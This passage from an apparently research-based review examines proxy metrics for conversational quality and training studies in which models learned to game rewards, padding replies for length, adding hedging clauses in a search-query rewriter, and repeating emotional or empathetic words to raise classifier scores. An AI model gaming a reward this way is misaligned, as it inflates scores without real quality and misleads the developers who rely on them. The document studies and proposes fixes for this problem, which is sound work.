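Relevant response volume = Σ relevance × length

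A long answer on an unrelated subject now adds nothing to the score, but padding still raises it if the padding stays on the subject. A directly relevant answer of 50 words scores 100, and the same content spread over 100 words scores 200. A tangential answer of 100 words also scores 100. Two companion measures don't depend on length. They are the proportion of planned topics that the participant covered and the number of relevant responses on unplanned topics.

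The team used these measures to compare five AI interviewers in interviews with 450 people on three subjects. One interviewer scored highest on both relevant volume and coverage. It asked specific questions about every planned topic, followed up when an answer lacked detail and moved on from topics the participant had already covered. Another interviewer tended to repeat its question when an answer was too thin, and one participant complained that it had asked the same thing six times. Such repetition can lengthen a transcript without adding to its content.

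### Self-disclosure

Researchers who rate self-disclosure consider how private the content is, whereas a pronoun count measures how often people refer to themselves. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study of chatbot users, scores each message from 1 to 3 for its disclosure of information, thoughts and feelings. Four example sentences from its scoring guide show how pronoun counts and ratings can differ.

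| Example | First-person words | Share of all words | Rated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think feeding wild birds can be harmful." | 1 | 13% | None |
| "I'm 25, and I work at a local bakery." | 2 | 22% | Some |
| "I've struggled with insomnia for years and tried multiple medications." | 1 | 10% | High |
| "I hate myself for lashing out at my friend and regret it deeply." | 3 | 23% | High |

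The sentence about insomnia reveals much more than the one about the bakery but has half as many first-person words. The insomnia sentence has the same number as the sentence about birds, which isn't about the writer's life.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) codes a message as no disclosure if it doesn't mention the user, low if it mentions the user without sensitive content, and high if it is personal, sensitive or vulnerable. Counting pronouns can help to separate no disclosure from low disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the content is sensitive. A model that applied the full scheme agreed with three human annotators 92% of the time on average, so software can measure depth of disclosure reasonably well if it considers meaning.

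Rated depth also behaves differently from a count when a message gets longer. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) rates informational, cognitive and emotional disclosure separately as absent, low or high, then combines them:

- 0 if the message discloses nothing
- 1 if all the disclosure is low
- 2 if exactly one kind is high
- 3 if at least two kinds are high

Someone who lists ten ordinary facts about themselves still scores 1, while a count of first-person pronouns could increase with every fact.

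A raw pronoun count tends to rise with length because each extra sentence can add pronouns. If 8% of someone's words are first-person pronouns, a 50-word answer will contain about four and a 150-word answer about 12, even if the longer answer is no more revealing. A survey chatbot such as AURA, whose composite score includes both length and self-disclosure, would partly reward length twice if it measured self-disclosure by a raw pronoun count.

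Dividing by word count removes this advantage but can penalise detail. Suppose a player writes "I hated the boss fight" and then adds "because the camera swings behind the wall and the second phase gives no warning". The answer is now much more specific, but its share of first-person pronouns has fallen from 20% to about 5%. New text raises the share only if it contains a higher proportion of these pronouns than the text before it. Explanations of how something works or what happened to other people usually lower it.

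In real conversations, different signs of self-disclosure can be most frequent on different topics. *Discourse Behavior of Older Adults Interacting With a Dialogue Agent* (2019) measured self-disclosure by words per turn, first-person pronouns and emotional words, among other cues, because researchers had no well-defined set of cues. Participants used the most first-person pronouns in the opening greeting session and when talking about themselves and their families, topics that need not involve deep disclosure. They used more words per turn and more emotional words on topics the study classed as hard.

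Even an accurate measure of self-disclosure may be a poor guide to informativeness. In the game-trailer study, the number of personal attributes people mentioned when introducing themselves correlated at only 0.25 with the specificity of their answers and 0.13 with their total word count. This is not surprising, since a player's age and marital status have little to do with what they thought of a trailer. In interviews about people's lives, some kinds of disclosure are more useful. Responses that showed why something mattered to the participant, which pronoun counts don't measure, were more likely to contribute to the findings in *What Makes a Good Response?*, even at equal length and relevance.

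### Emotional words

The simplest tools for measuring emotion in text use dictionaries, which the World Happiness Report (2022) describes as lists of words that people usually associate with a particular emotion. One widely used tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), checks each word in a text against its lists and reports the matches as a percentage of all the words. VADER also starts from a list, but it gives each listed word a strength between −4 and 4, adjusts for features such as negation and emphasis, and rescales the sum to between −1 and 1. Han and colleagues use VADER to classify users' comments about interview chatbots as positive, neutral or negative.

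Take the sentence "I am not happy with this train." A LIWC-style count finds one positive word in seven, so it scores the sentence as 14% positive emotion. VADER starts with a strength of 2.7 for "happy", multiplies it by −0.74 because of "not" and gets a total of about −2.0. The rescaled score is

−2.0 / √(2.0² + 15) = −0.46

VADER therefore correctly classifies the sentence as negative, but neither score indicates what is wrong with the train. If the passenger adds a useful detail, "It reached Leeds forty minutes behind schedule", the LIWC percentage halves to 7% and VADER's score stays the same. If she instead repeats her complaint word for word, which adds no information, the LIWC percentage stays the same and VADER's score becomes more negative, at −0.72.

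Percentages can also vary widely in short texts. *Dissonance between posts of health agencies and public comments regarding COVID-19* used LIWC and found that positive words made up an average of 5.67% of public comments on Facebook, with a standard deviation of 14.07 percentage points. A one-word comment such as "Thanks" can score 100%. Researchers can reduce this problem by pooling text. *Sharing feelings online* applied LIWC to a year of each participant's Facebook posts and comments, an average of about 2,486 words per person. One extra emotional word changes the percentage by about 0.04 points in a text of that length, but by ten points in a ten-word chat reply.

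Dictionaries can also assign emotions that a writer never mentions. In an example from *A year of pandemic*, someone in Auckland tweeted that few people were wearing masks and that distancing was no better. Using the NRC lexicon, which scores words for eight emotions, the study gave the tweet 6 for anger, 4 for disgust and 2 each for anticipation and surprise. The writer may have been angry, but could also have been worried or just describing what they saw.

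Researchers have tested these scores against people's own reports of how they feel. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, found that people's reports of how they felt during the day neither predicted nor followed from their use of emotional words on Facebook. Warren (2019), in *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*, describes a similar result for everyday speech, where LIWC's positive and negative emotion scores had no significant association with how the speakers said they felt at the time.

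Other evidence suggests that emotional language carries some information about the person using it. *New research finds our vocabularies can act as a window* (Dolan, 2020) describes a study of the emotional words people produce spontaneously. People with larger vocabularies for negative emotions tended to have more psychological distress and poorer physical health, and the opposite was true of positive vocabularies. This doesn't contradict the null results, because vocabulary is the range of different words someone uses, and repeating "happy" ten times doesn't enlarge it. The finding also concerns differences between people, so it doesn't validate a score that changes from message to message.

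Even if emotional words tracked feelings perfectly, they might not track informativeness. The game player's answer, "I love it, it looks interesting", scored 0 for specificity, but at least one of its six words is emotional. The 53-word answer that scored 2 has a much smaller share of emotional words, and a dictionary might count its "fighting" as anger.

Evidence about an interviewer's own emotional language is more indirect. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, the best responses came after follow-up and direct questions, while exchanges with support or rapport-building ranked fourth among five groups of techniques. Warmth may still help, since interviewers build rapport partly to get better answers later, and the study looked at each exchange separately. But the ranking means that counting supportive remarks is a poor way to identify the exchanges that produce the most useful material.

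### From correlation to optimisation

Most of these correlations come from text that nobody wrote to raise a score. The game-trailer study's correlation of 0.55 between length and specificity is close to the padding model's 0.58 at s = 0.5. If training raised s to 4, the model's correlation would fall to −0.32. A developer could not tell from the initial 0.58 whether this would happen.

The experiments with AI interviewers went further by changing how people were questioned and then examining the answers. In the web survey, a single follow-up per question improved the answers. With a limit of 44 questions, the students produced much more text, but with no detectable gain in specificity per answer. Neither interviewer learned from the length of the replies, so these results don't show what a chatbot would do if its goal were longer replies.

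*What Makes a Good Response?* suggests that its measures could be used as objectives for training interview systems with reinforcement learning. Relevance to the research questions would be a better objective than word count because it predicted quality much more strongly. But that result comes from human interviewers who had not been trained to raise a relevance score, and a system trained to raise that score could learn to exploit errors in the model that assigns it.

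## Training experiments on response length

Unlike the measurement studies, training experiments reward a model for length, or for something that correlates with length, and then examine its responses. Most so far have scored the model's own text rather than people's replies to it.

### A reward made only of length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer replies. They used three preference datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human judgements of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model, which was given an instruction such as being unhelpful for the worse reply. On each dataset, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from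 example replies, using a reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Replies grew longer in all three settings. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, the team sorted the replies from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. In WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only about 0.02 among replies of similar length, or 2% of the total gain. The share of the gain found among replies of similar length was 27% in RLCD and 53% in Stack. The rest of each gain came from the shift to longer replies.

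The WebGPT figure is rough because few replies from before training were as long as those after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Stack may have the highest share because its replies were already close to the length limit before training, which left less to gain from length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what a reply says:

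R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length, L, is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. In WebGPT, any 78-token reply scores 0.5 and any 156-token reply scores 1. Simulated raters built on OpenAI's models then compared the trained model's replies to 500 prompts with the starting model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Win rate (mean length in tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
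|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight replies, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model in every setting, so a developer could not have told from win rates alone which policy was trained on human preferences and which on token count.

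The last row of the table counts against the simplest explanation, that the raters liked long replies. In WebGPT, picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and no improvement, whereas training on length gave 118 tokens and a win rate of 56%, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy may have had to reach the target length by giving more description. Without the penalty, replies in WebGPT and RLCD were longer but won less often. The team did not test this explanation directly.

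Singhal and colleagues attributed the growth in length mainly to reward models. Later experiments have supported this explanation, but they have also shown replies growing longer under training methods that use no reward model.

### From preference data to longer replies

Singhal and colleagues found that the data mildly favoured longer replies, that the reward model used length as a shortcut, and that the policy trained with it produced longer replies.

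| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Growth in mean reply length | 130% | 27% | 59% |

The WebGPT data has the weakest preference for longer responses, but its reward model has the strongest correlation between length and reward, and response length grows by far the most during training. The size of the bias in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much training will amplify it.

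How much else a reward model can learn may better predict its reliance on length. Always choosing the longer reply gets 55.7% of WebGPT pairs right, and the trained reward model is less than six percentage points better. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence on each training pair and found it stayed close to zero for most pairs. Where the model was confident, it usually favoured the longer reply, even when that was the wrong choice. They concluded that reward models learn poorly from most comparisons and may rely too heavily on a few easy ones in which length predicts the preferred reply. Balancing the data so that long and short replies won equally often lowered the correlation in RLCD only from 0.67 to 0.62.

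In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, then used it to score 4,000 replies from a fine-tuned model. The scores rose clearly when plotted against the logarithm of reply length. Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder, meaning that it accompanies the qualities people wanted without being one of them. The comparisons that developers set aside for testing contain the same confounder, so a reward model that relies on length can pass an accuracy test.

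In a side experiment, Singhal and colleagues found that PPO doesn't lengthen replies under every reward. They trained a reward model on harmlessness alone, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short and usually harmless. Training a policy on those scores did not make its replies longer. The replies eventually started to look strange, though, which suggests that a policy could also raise its harmlessness score without becoming more harmless.

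### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂ to the same prompt x, it minimises

Loss = −log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r(y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how closely the policy stays to its starting point π₀. The implicit reward r(y) rises when training makes a reply more likely than it was under π₀, so the policy acts as its own reward model.

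In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two standard datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The preferred texts were only 5% to 8% longer, but after DPO the model's answers were about twice as long on average. Lower values of β, which let the model move further from its starting point, produced longer answers.

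Park and colleagues then compared the implicit reward with length. The two had little or no correlation on replies in the original datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on replies that the trained policy had written. A developer who checked only the original data would have found almost no length bias.

The formula gives one reason why length matters. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens:

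r(y) = β Σ log [π(token) / π₀(token)]

If β is 0.1 and training makes every token in a reply 5% more likely, DPO's implicit reward is 0.49 for a 100-token reply and 0.98 for a 200-token one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. It also describes a variant that reduces this sensitivity and shortens replies by 10% to 40% while improving performance, which means that much of the extra length was unnecessary.

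In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, standard DPO reached its highest GPT-4-judged win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data. By then, its replies were almost twice as long as the starting model's. Further training raised length and KL divergence but not the win rate, much like the later part of an overoptimisation curve. A run with a length penalty kept improving for two full passes and finished with a higher win rate, which suggests that the early increase in length had kept the standard run from learning subtler preferences.

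Singhal and colleagues also tried DPO in their three settings. Replies grew from 100 to 164 tokens in WebGPT, from 203 to 248 in Stack and from 59 to 68 in RLCD. The growth was smaller than with PPO in each setting, so dropping the separate reward model may have reduced it but did not prevent it.

### Loss averaging in GRPO

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human preferences with a program that checks the final answer. Such a program does not reward replies for being long, but replies from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero still grew longer throughout its training. Its developers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason.

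Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method behind that model. GRPO samples a group of G answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage A. This is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1. Apart from a limit on the size of each update, GRPO maximises

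J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of its token t divided by the old one.

GRPO's length bias comes from the term 1/|oᵢ|, which divides by the answer's length in tokens. A wrong answer of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 400 tokens receives only 0.0025. For right answers, each token gets more credit when the answer is short. GRPO therefore favours short answers when the policy is right and long ones when it is wrong.

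Liu and colleagues removed this term, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method. Answers grew longer as rewards rose with both methods, but they kept growing after rewards had nearly levelled off only with ordinary GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers with no loss of accuracy. Part of the growth in length therefore goes with better performance, and part comes from the averaging.

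The same team found that all five open-source PPO implementations it inspected divided by answer length, although PPO's own formula does not. One was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues had used in 2023, so the code may have caused some of the growth in reply length in their experiments. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the harmlessness reward did not lengthen replies in the same set-up.

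Other results support this account but suggest that the effect varies. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two simpler training methods and found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. *R²PO* (2026) found that right answers stayed at 212 tokens between an early and a later stage of GRPO training, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. This fits the prediction, but the test had only 100 questions and the difference is small.

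*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the direction of the bias depends on accuracy. Replies get shorter when most answers are right, because the preference for short right answers dominates, and longer when most are wrong. The paper considers the effect fairly minor in GRPO, where the two tendencies roughly balance, and more serious in the related method GSPO, where right answers dominate the updates and replies keep getting shorter. Replies can also get shorter when a program checks the answers, as they did for two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

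In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) advises developers to watch for responses gradually getting longer while accuracy stays flat. The book is a guide to training on one or a few graphics processors, and it presents this symptom as a diagnostic rule rather than the result of a measured run. Its two remedies conflict. In one chapter, Verma recommends Dr. GRPO. In a later chapter, Verma attributes the problem to averaging over all the tokens in a batch and recommends averaging within each answer first, as the original GRPO formula does.

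A batch of two answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, shows the difference.

| | 100-token answer | 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging within each answer first: weight per token | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| Averaging within each answer first: weight of whole answer | 50% | 50% |
| Averaging over all tokens: weight per token | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Averaging over all tokens: weight of whole answer | 20% | 80% |

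Verma is right that long answers dominate when all tokens count equally. But a long wrong answer then receives a heavier total penalty, which should discourage length. The diluted penalty described in the later chapter comes from averaging within each answer first. Dr. GRPO divides every answer by the same constant, so its weights have the same proportions as those in the bottom two rows.

Weighting tokens equally doesn't guarantee stable lengths either. *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of training a trillion-parameter model, used a token-level loss and reports that responses kept growing, with extra verbosity spread evenly across problems. It attributes this effect, which it calls "length inertia", to the greater total credit that long answers receive. When the rules did not require a response to stop after its final answer, the model also added useless text at the end, which quickly increased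 length but not reward. Requiring an end-of-response marker fixed this.

### Hedging in a video-search query rewriter

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe padding in a system for a commercial product. CoRe is a 7-billion-parameter model at TikTok that rewrites a search query using the last video the person watched. It doesn't converse with anyone, but it writes short texts for a score and retrains on the results. The score comes from the relevance model that ranks videos in the live search engine:

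r = (C^1.1 / N) × (C / Z)^0.05

C is the rewrite's average relevance to videos that people clicked on, N is its relevance to videos they saw and ignored, and Z is its relevance to five random videos. A good rewrite should match the clicked videos and not the others.

During a pilot deployment, the average rewrite grew longer each week and more rewrites reached the 30-token limit, while the reward measures kept improving. Wen and colleagues found two causes. First, the policy had begun to add hedging clauses that named several things the searcher might have meant. This raised C and left N almost unchanged, because the relevance model gives slightly higher scores to texts that share words with a video, and the clicked videos covered a wider range of meanings than the ignored ones. Second, the relevance model received only the first 30 tokens, so running past the limit did not lower a rewrite's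 reward.

The fix multiplies the reward by

min(25 / length, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^c

where c is 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. The first factor discourages length above 25 tokens and the second discourages running into the limit. Together they are mild, because a 30-token rewrite that hits the limit loses only about 3% of its reward. A hedge that raised C by 3% without affecting the other scores would still pay for itself.

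The team tested the fix by training two candidates on the same week of data and evaluating both on the following week. With the penalty, the average rewrite fell from 27.56 tokens to 22.89, and the share that hit the limit fell from 82% to 38%. The main reward rose from 1.334 to 1.352, but this is weak evidence of better rewrites because the main reward includes the penalty, and avoiding the penalty could account for a gain of about this size. Relevance to clicked videos is a better measure because it excludes the penalty, and it rose from 0.374 to 0.394. Hedging was supposed to inflate this score, so the increase suggests that hedging was an easy way to raise it but not the best one.

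Wen and colleagues noticed the problem because they tracked length and the share of rewrites hitting the limit separately from the reward. They now deploy a new version only if three reward measures improve and four stability measures, including these two, stay within set ranges. Over five months, 16 of 20 weekly candidates passed. Three of the other four failed for instability, and a check on reward alone would have passed them. In live tests, the rewriter reduced how often people had to change their queries. Those tests did not compare hedged rewrites with concise ones, so how much hedging harmed searchers is unknown.

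### Useful length and padding

Longer answers can be better, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they may be more informative. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the model briefly answered paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and added a long explanation. Another question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The model first gave one sentence about muscle memory. After training, its answer was longer but not clearly better. It added several more possible reasons, some about medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

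Reasoning models provide the strongest evidence that length can be necessary. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the CL-bench benchmark from 22.8% to 24.6% but also made responses much longer. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a penalty for reasoning beyond 8,000 tokens. Average reasoning length fell from 10,481 to 4,012 tokens, and accuracy fell to 20.9%, below its level before reinforcement learning, which suggests that at least some of the extra text had improved accuracy.

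Length that helps for one purpose can be unwelcome for another. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that training a chat model on more examples of long reasoning improved its scores on science and mathematics benchmarks. However, the model also produced excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking, which Mistral's developers considered unnatural in a general-purpose chat model. Someone asking when the next train leaves doesn't want a page of reasoning, even if it makes the answer slightly more likely to be right.

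Comparing replies of equal length is one way to separate better content from extra words. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) did this for a small reasoning model on mathematics questions. It varied answer length without using any reward, by switching prompt templates, cutting answers short, or steering the model along an internal direction linked to length. At about 1,000 tokens, the model trained with reinforcement learning was 7.3 to 13.9 percentage points more accurate than the best of these length-only controls. The trained model had therefore learned more than how to write longer answers, unlike the WebGPT policy, whose reward gain nearly vanished at equal length.

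Changing the length of a trained model's answers shows whether more text would still help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, steering the same model towards shorter or longer answers gave these results. Tokens per correct answer is the mean length divided by the accuracy.

| | Mean length (tokens) | Accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered shorter | 1,130 | 61.5% | 1,840 |
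| Not steered | 2,514 | 75.1% | 3,350 |
| Steered longer | 4,802 | 69.8% | 6,880 |

Accuracy rises by almost 14 points as response length increases from 1,130 to 2,514 tokens. It then falls by about five points as length nearly doubles.

Tokens per correct answer measures Verma's symptom. If accuracy stays at 50% while answers grow from 500 to 800 tokens, the ratio rises from 1,000 to 1,600. It is easy to compute during training and is a good warning sign, but developers need to read it alongside accuracy. In the table, the ratio almost doubles over the range where added length is useful and doubles again where it does harm. On CL-bench, counting both reasoning and answer tokens, the length penalty cut the ratio from about 53,000 to 27,600 while making the model worse. Training a model to minimise the ratio would turn it into another proxy metric, which a policy could improve by giving up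 on hard questions.

Tracking a fixed set of easy questions gives clearer evidence of waste. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) selects questions that a model already answers reliably and follows them through the rest of training. It measures the average answer length for each saved version of the model that meets a chosen accuracy on those questions, and uses the shortest average as a reference. If the chosen accuracy is 100%, longer answers can't be more accurate, so any length above the reference is excess. In its training run on mathematics problems, accuracy on the easy questions stayed roughly level while answers kept getting longer. The extra reasoning may still have helped with harder questions.

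All of these measurements are easiest when each question has one correct answer, but most conversations don't have one. Developers sometimes score replies with a rubric, a list of things that a good reply should contain or avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that replies grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training on such scores. Across 500 prompts and eight stages of training, longer replies satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length had almost no relation to the items that required something to be absent. A long reply has more chances to mention what the rubric asks for. It also makes more claims that could be wrong, which the paper links to problems with factual accuracy. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the rubric caused the growth.

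*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) had a similar result with professional questions in law and finance. Replies grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900 by the end of training with every grading model the researchers tried. They concluded that they could not tell from this whether the replies had become more thorough or just wordier. To find out, they would have needed to compare replies of equal length or have experts check the extra 2,500 to 3,000 tokens.

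## Training experiments on emotional language and empathy scores

A reward for length requires only a token count, while rewards for emotional language usually come from a classifier or a scoring formula. A model can sometimes raise its score on these by adding emotional words that add no information. The clearest example is from a system that names emotions rather than holding conversations.

### Emotional words as guesses

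Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to watch a short video of someone speaking and list the emotions the person seems to feel. The model can use any words, so the score has to treat "joyful" and "happy" as the same answer. It reduces each word to a base form, merges synonyms, and then uses an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions such as "worried" around broader ones such as "fear", to replace each specific emotion with the broader one. The resulting groups are then compared with those in the human labels:

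Score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of groups in the answer that are correct, and recall is the share of groups in the labels that the answer includes. The final score is an average over five emotion wheels.

Suppose the human labels for a clip are "worried", "annoyed" and "disappointed", and that one wheel places these under fear, anger and sadness.

| Model's answer | Words | Precision | Recall | Score |
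|---|---|---|---|---|
| worried, annoyed | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| worried, anxious, nervous, annoyed, irritated, frustrated | 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| the same six words and "sad" | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the same six words and "joyful" | 7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The four near-synonyms in the six-word answer do not lower its score. A word from a new group adds 0.20 if it is right and subtracts 0.13 if it is wrong, so in this example including it raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 40%. Even a near-synonym may raise the score, because the wheels group words differently and a word that adds nothing on one wheel could match a label on another.

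Lian and colleagues first trained their model on about 31,000 clips with supervised learning, then used this score as a reward in GRPO on 1,000 clips with human labels. The model began to give long answers full of redundant emotional words, which took longer to generate and were harder to read. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the project, adds that the team had removed the KL penalty, which usually limits such drift, because it was holding back performance.

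The team then tried multiplying the score by a length penalty whenever the answer had more words (m) than there were human labels (n). The table shows the effect of each penalty on the seven-word answer that scored 1.00 above, and the average score on 532 test clips after training.

| Penalty | Multiplier when m > n | Reward for the seven-word answer | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
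| None | 1 | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| Logarithmic | log n / log m | 0.56 | 68.05 |
| Ratio | n / m | 0.43 | 67.79 |
| Strict | 1 / (m − n + 1) | 0.20 | 67.60 |

The two-word answer keeps its reward of 0.80 under every penalty, so it now scores higher than the padded answer. All three penalties stopped the overlong answers. Lian and colleagues prefer the other two to the strict one, which halves the reward for one extra word and made the reward decline during training. The logarithmic penalty isn't always the mildest, because if a clip has only one human label, log n is zero and any longer answer gets no reward.

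The group's previous model, trained without reinforcement learning, scored 62.52. Reinforcement learning added 5.9 points without a penalty and 5.1 to 5.5 points with one, so most of the improvement did not depend on padding, which made the answers worse to read. The paper marks the answers as overlong but doesn't give word counts, so the amount of padding is unclear.

The model trained with the logarithmic penalty got better at recognising basic emotions but slightly worse, on all four test sets, at judging whether a speaker's attitude was positive or negative. Lian and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the model's tendency, despite the penalty, to produce nuanced emotional terms when a simple label would do.

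Other rewards in the project failed more clearly. One rewarded the model when the emotional words in its reasoning matched those in its answer, which can happen even when both are wrong about the speaker's emotion. *AffectGPT-R1* reports that using this reward alone lowered the test score from 62.52 to 57.55.

This is good evidence that a scoring formula can encourage surplus emotional words, but the task is emotion recognition. The output is a list of labels that nobody reads for comfort or advice, and the human labels limit how long it should be. Replies in a conversation have no such limit, and people may welcome some repetition of sympathy.

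### Empathy rewards with several parts

The nearest equivalent in dialogue comes from a chatbot for Self-Attachment Technique, a self-administered psychotherapy in which people imagine caring for themselves as a child. Law, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique*, wanted the chatbot's stock messages in Mandarin to sound more empathetic. They used PPO to train a small language model, a Chinese version of GPT-2, to rewrite the messages. Its reward was a weighted sum of scores for empathy, meaning and fluency, where

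Fluency = 1 / perplexity − repetition penalty

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so ordinary grammatical sentences have low perplexity. Each part of the reward except empathy blocks a way of gaming the other parts.

| Part of the reward | How it works | Exploit it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | A classifier scores how strongly the message resembles highly empathetic examples | None, since this is the main target |
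| Meaning | A classifier scores how well the message matches the stock message it came from | Warm messages with the wrong content |
| Inverse perplexity | A language model scores how predictable the text is | Ungrammatical strings of empathetic words |
| Repetition penalty | Each repeated word lowers the reward, apart from common words such as "the" | Repeating the words that the classifiers favour |

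When Law and colleagues removed the repetition penalty, the model exploited the empathy and meaning scores by repeating empathetic terms and keywords. This is emotional-word inflation in text written for a conversation, but the paper describes it in one sentence, without examples or counts.

The perplexity term would not have been much of an obstacle. Repeated text is easy for language models to predict, so repetition can lower perplexity and raise the fluency score. The term is also small, and cutting perplexity from 20 to 10 raises it only from 0.05 to 0.10. The empathy score, by contrast, has no fixed maximum because it is the classifier's raw output before conversion to a probability. A message that the classifier already rates as highly empathetic can still score higher by becoming more extreme.

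The repetition penalty has a gap too, because it counts only repeated words. It would not penalise a message for using "sorry", "sad" and "heartbroken" together, and it would not have caught the near-synonyms that filled the answers in *AffectGPT-RL*.

Law and colleagues found that results varied greatly between training runs and depended heavily on the weights. They also trained a second rewriter with supervised learning, using the same empathy classifier as part of its training objective, and tested the chatbots in trials with 42 people in total. Among users of the reinforcement-learning version, 85% agreed that it seemed highly empathetic, compared with 86% for the supervised version. The reinforcement-learning version did better on fluency, with 96% finding its responses natural compared with 77%. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference in empathy.

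An earlier system used a similar reward to guard against generic sympathy. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, built PARTNER to suggest more empathetic versions of replies on TalkLife, a site where people support one another with their mental health. They recognised that a system could appear to solve the task by turning every reply into "That must have been really hard for you". The reward PARTNER maximised was

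r = 1.0 × change in empathy + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × mutual information

Fluency again comes from perplexity. Coherence is the probability that a new sentence belongs with the rest of the reply, which discourages congratulating someone on a promotion just after commiserating over a lost job. Mutual information measures how closely the reply fits the post it answers:

Mutual information = ½ log p(reply | post) + ½ log p(post | reply)

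The second term is high if a language model could guess the post from the reply. "I understand how you feel" fits almost any post, so it makes the post little easier to guess. If mentioning the user's lost job made the post 1,000 times easier to guess, it would add 3.5 to the mutual information (using natural logarithms) but only 0.35 to the total reward, about a third of what an extra point of empathy would add.

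The empathy score runs from 0 to 6 and adds three ratings of up to 2 points each, for expressing warmth or compassion, showing an understanding of the person's experience, and asking about it. A reply that only expresses sympathy can therefore score no more than 2, however many emotional words it contains.

| System | Gain in empathy score | Distinct word pairs per word |
|---|---|---|
| MIME, an existing empathetic dialogue model | 1.21 | 0.02 |
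| PARTNER before reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| PARTNER without mutual information | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| PARTNER with the full reward | 1.64 | 0.38 |

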